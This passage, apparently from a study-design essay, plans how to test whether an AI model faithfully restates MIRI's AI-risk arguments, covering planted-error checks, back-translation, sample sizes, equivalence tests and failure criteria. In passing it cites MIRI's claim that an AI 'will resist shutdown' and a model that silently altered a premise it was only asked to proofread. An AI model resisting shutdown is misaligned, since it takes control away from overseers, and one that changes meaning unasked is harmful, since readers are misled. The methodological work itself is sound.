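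Oksanen also made harmless changes, such as replacing a decimal point with a comma, to measure false alarms. The study should include harmless rewordings too, because a judge who objects to everything will catch every error.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows how to keep such a test fair. Twelve experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. The researchers discarded 8 of the 34 changed scores because experts disagreed about the right score or would have needed knowledge from outside the video. In comparisons between a planted score and a sound one, the experts agreed less with the planted score about 77% of the time, against 50% by chance. That is useful but far from perfect, and a missing condition may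 be harder to notice than a score that is two points off.

Judges also vary in how reliably they catch errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people reviewed lists of translation errors to which the researchers had added false entries. On average the reviewers removed most of them, but a minority often left them in. The organisers should therefore report each judge's results and decide beforehand how many misses would disqualify someone. They should also count major and minor errors separately, as *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) did in its study of 607 reviewers at a medical journal.

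The detection rate determines how far a favourable verdict on the model can be trusted. Suppose half of the model's restatements contain a serious error, and judges wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones. If the judges catch 70% of the serious errors, a quarter of the restatements they accept will be seriously wrong. If they catch 95%, about 5% will be.

### Translating the argument back

As a further check, someone who has not seen the original could translate the restatement back into MIRI's vocabulary. MIRI's researchers could then compare the result with the original, which is easier than judging a text written for forecasters.

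This check can miss errors that cancel each other. Suppose a model changes MIRI's claim that an AI "will resist shutdown" to "may resist shutdown" for forecasters, and the back-translator restores "will" because that is what MIRI usually says. The back-translation matches the original, but forecasters have read a weaker claim.

Oksanen measured this effect. Before the model was trained on the manuals, its translations back into English revealed 87% of the planted errors, excluding missing conditions. After training, they revealed only 67%. For obligations that Oksanen had weakened, such as "must" changed to "should", the share fell from 94% to 30%, because the model had learned the English manuals' usual wording. Its translation quality scores rose at the same time. A back-translator who knows MIRI's work very well could therefore be worse for this purpose than one who knows only its vocabulary.

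Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, are more optimistic. They found that current models, when told to translate faithfully, mostly reproduce awkward phrasing instead of repairing it. They also scored six models on translating text into another language and back, and the scores ranked the models almost exactly as users did. Oksanen's model was small and specially trained, so its hiding rate is probably higher than a leading model's would be.

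But ranking models is easier than checking one text. Oksanen cites earlier research in which scores based on back translation matched human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences. Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), compared the method with native speakers' checks of a European survey and found that it raised quite a number of false alarms and missed many problems. The study should use back translation only to find possible errors, never to conclude that a restatement is accurate. It should also back-translate the versions with planted errors and count how many of the errors disappear.

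### How many judgements?

The study can also include an imitation test. MIRI's researchers would see two restatements of the same argument, one by a colleague and one by the model, and say which the colleague wrote. By guessing, they would be right about 50% of the time.

Suppose the judges can really tell the two apart 65% of the time. The organisers want an 80% chance of detecting this, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the judges are only guessing. The number of independent judgements they need is

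[1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 85

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal curve for those two chances, and 0.15 is the difference between 65% and 50%.

Ten answers from one judge provide less information than ten answers from ten judges, because a judge who is good at spotting the model will tend to be right repeatedly. If any two answers from the same judge have a correlation of ρ, and each judge gives *m* answers, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten answers per judge and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9. The study then needs 162 judgements, which requires 17 judges.

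Fewer judges can sometimes be enough if each gives more answers. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, worked out the limits of this approach for medical trials where, for example, the number of midwifery teams is fixed but each team can see more women. Applied to judges, their rule is that the number of judges must exceed the number of independent judgements required multiplied by the correlation. Detecting 65% therefore takes at least nine judges. Twelve judges would need to give 22 answers each, or 264 in all, about three times the original 85.

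Showing that judges *cannot* tell the versions apart is harder. The study needs about 214 independent judgements to establish that the rate is within 10 points of chance. The table shows how many answers each judge would have to give at a correlation of 0.1.

| Judges | Answers each to detect 65% | Answers each to show 40–60% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 | Impossible |
| 20 | 7 | Impossible |
| 30 | 4 | 23 |
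| 41 | 3 | 10 |

Twelve judges can never supply the equivalent of more than 120 independent judgements, even if they answer questions for a year.

These figures are still too low if some arguments are much easier to restate than others, because answers about the same argument will then be alike too. If that correlation is 0.1, ten arguments provide at most as much information as 100 independent judgements, however many people read them. This is why the test uses two dozen short arguments instead of a few long ones. A small pilot should estimate both correlations before the organisers set the final numbers.

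### Why finding no difference is not enough

In a study with only 20 independent judgements, judges would have to get at least 15 right before the organisers could report a difference by the usual standard. Judges with a long-run accuracy of 65% would fall short about three times in four. The organisers might then announce that MIRI's own researchers could not tell the model from a colleague, when the study was too small to show whether they could. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes this kind of mistake as one of the most widespread in the scientific literature.

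*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method for testing equivalence, which is to assume that the difference is large enough to matter and test whether the data rule this out. Here the organisers would test whether the true rate could be as low as 40%, and then whether it could be as high as 60%. They could claim equivalence only if they rejected both possibilities, which means that the 90% confidence interval would have to lie entirely between those limits.

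With 214 independent judgements, 110 correct answers would give an interval of about 46% to 57%, so the organisers could claim equivalence. With 120 correct, the interval would be about 50% to 62%, and the result would be undetermined because it would show neither a clear difference from chance nor equivalence. A very large study could show both a difference and equivalence. If judges got 540 out of 1,000 right, they could tell the versions apart, but only slightly better than by guessing.

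The organisers also have to justify the 10-point margin. Judges would score 60% if they recognised the model's version one time in five and guessed the rest of the time. The margin may be too generous if what they recognise is that a central premise is missing. A 5-point margin would be stricter but require four times as many judgements.

Even a convincing equivalence result would not prove fidelity. MIRI's judges might fail to tell the versions apart because the colleague and the model both left out the same premise, or because the judges missed it in both. The claim-by-claim marks, the planted errors and the readers' answers are better evidence about content, and the organisers should use the claim-by-claim marks as the main measure of fidelity.

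### Small communities, factions and familiar prose

It may be hard to find 41 people who know MIRI's argument well enough to judge it. The best-qualified people would often have written the arguments, restatements or questions, so they could not judge the same material. The organisers could recruit people outside MIRI who share its view, but would have to check their knowledge first, perhaps by asking them the questions about the original arguments. They could also use fewer judges, aim only to detect large differences, and pool the results of several studies later. Either option would be better than recruiting people who have only read about the doom camp.

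Members of a camp also disagree with one another. If one faction accepts 90% of the restatements and another of equal size accepts 30%, the average of 60% describes neither. The organisers should ask judges beforehand where they stand on a few known disagreements, such as whether powerful AI is likely to arrive suddenly, and report each group's results separately. The author still decides what the argument means, so a judge who thinks the author is wrong, or unrepresentative of the camp, should say so in a separate answer.

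Many judges will recognise a model's prose, and in a small community they may recognise a colleague's too. They could identify the model every time without finding a fault in its argument, so a high identification rate does not prove that a restatement is unfaithful. A human editor who does not know who wrote each version could make them more alike in length, layout and phrasing. A model should not do this editing, because Claude Haiku once reversed a student's premise when asked to correct grammar. Judges should also quote the words they used to identify the model, so that the organisers can separate clues about style from errors in the argument.

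Some judges may also mark a text down because they think a model wrote it. The organisers could measure this by telling a random half of the judges that a person wrote a restatement and the other half that a model wrote the same restatement. Any difference in the fidelity scores would come from the label. The organisers should tell the judges about the deception afterwards.

### What would count against translation

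Before the study, the organisers should write down which results would count as failures and what would have failed in each case. The most damaging result would be if forecasters who read the restatements by MIRI's own members answered no more questions correctly than those who read the originals. Restating the argument would then not have helped, even when done by someone who understood it. To support that conclusion, the study would need enough readers to rule out a useful improvement. If MIRI's judges rejected every version that forecasters found clear, this would suggest that the clarity came from removing the parts that forecasters do not accept.

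If the human versions succeeded and the model's failed, the result would show only that this model failed with those instructions. A newer model might do better a few months later, so the organisers should keep some of the unpublished arguments secret and reuse them. If the judges missed most of the planted errors, the test would have failed, and favourable marks for any version would mean little.

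Restatements could also be faithful and clear but useless. To check this, each forecaster would name the step of the argument they most doubt and say what evidence would change their mind. The author, without knowing which version the forecaster read, would then say whether the argument depends on that step. If readers of the restatements named such steps no more often than readers of the originals, even the modest hope that translation helps the camps find their cruxes would look doubtful.
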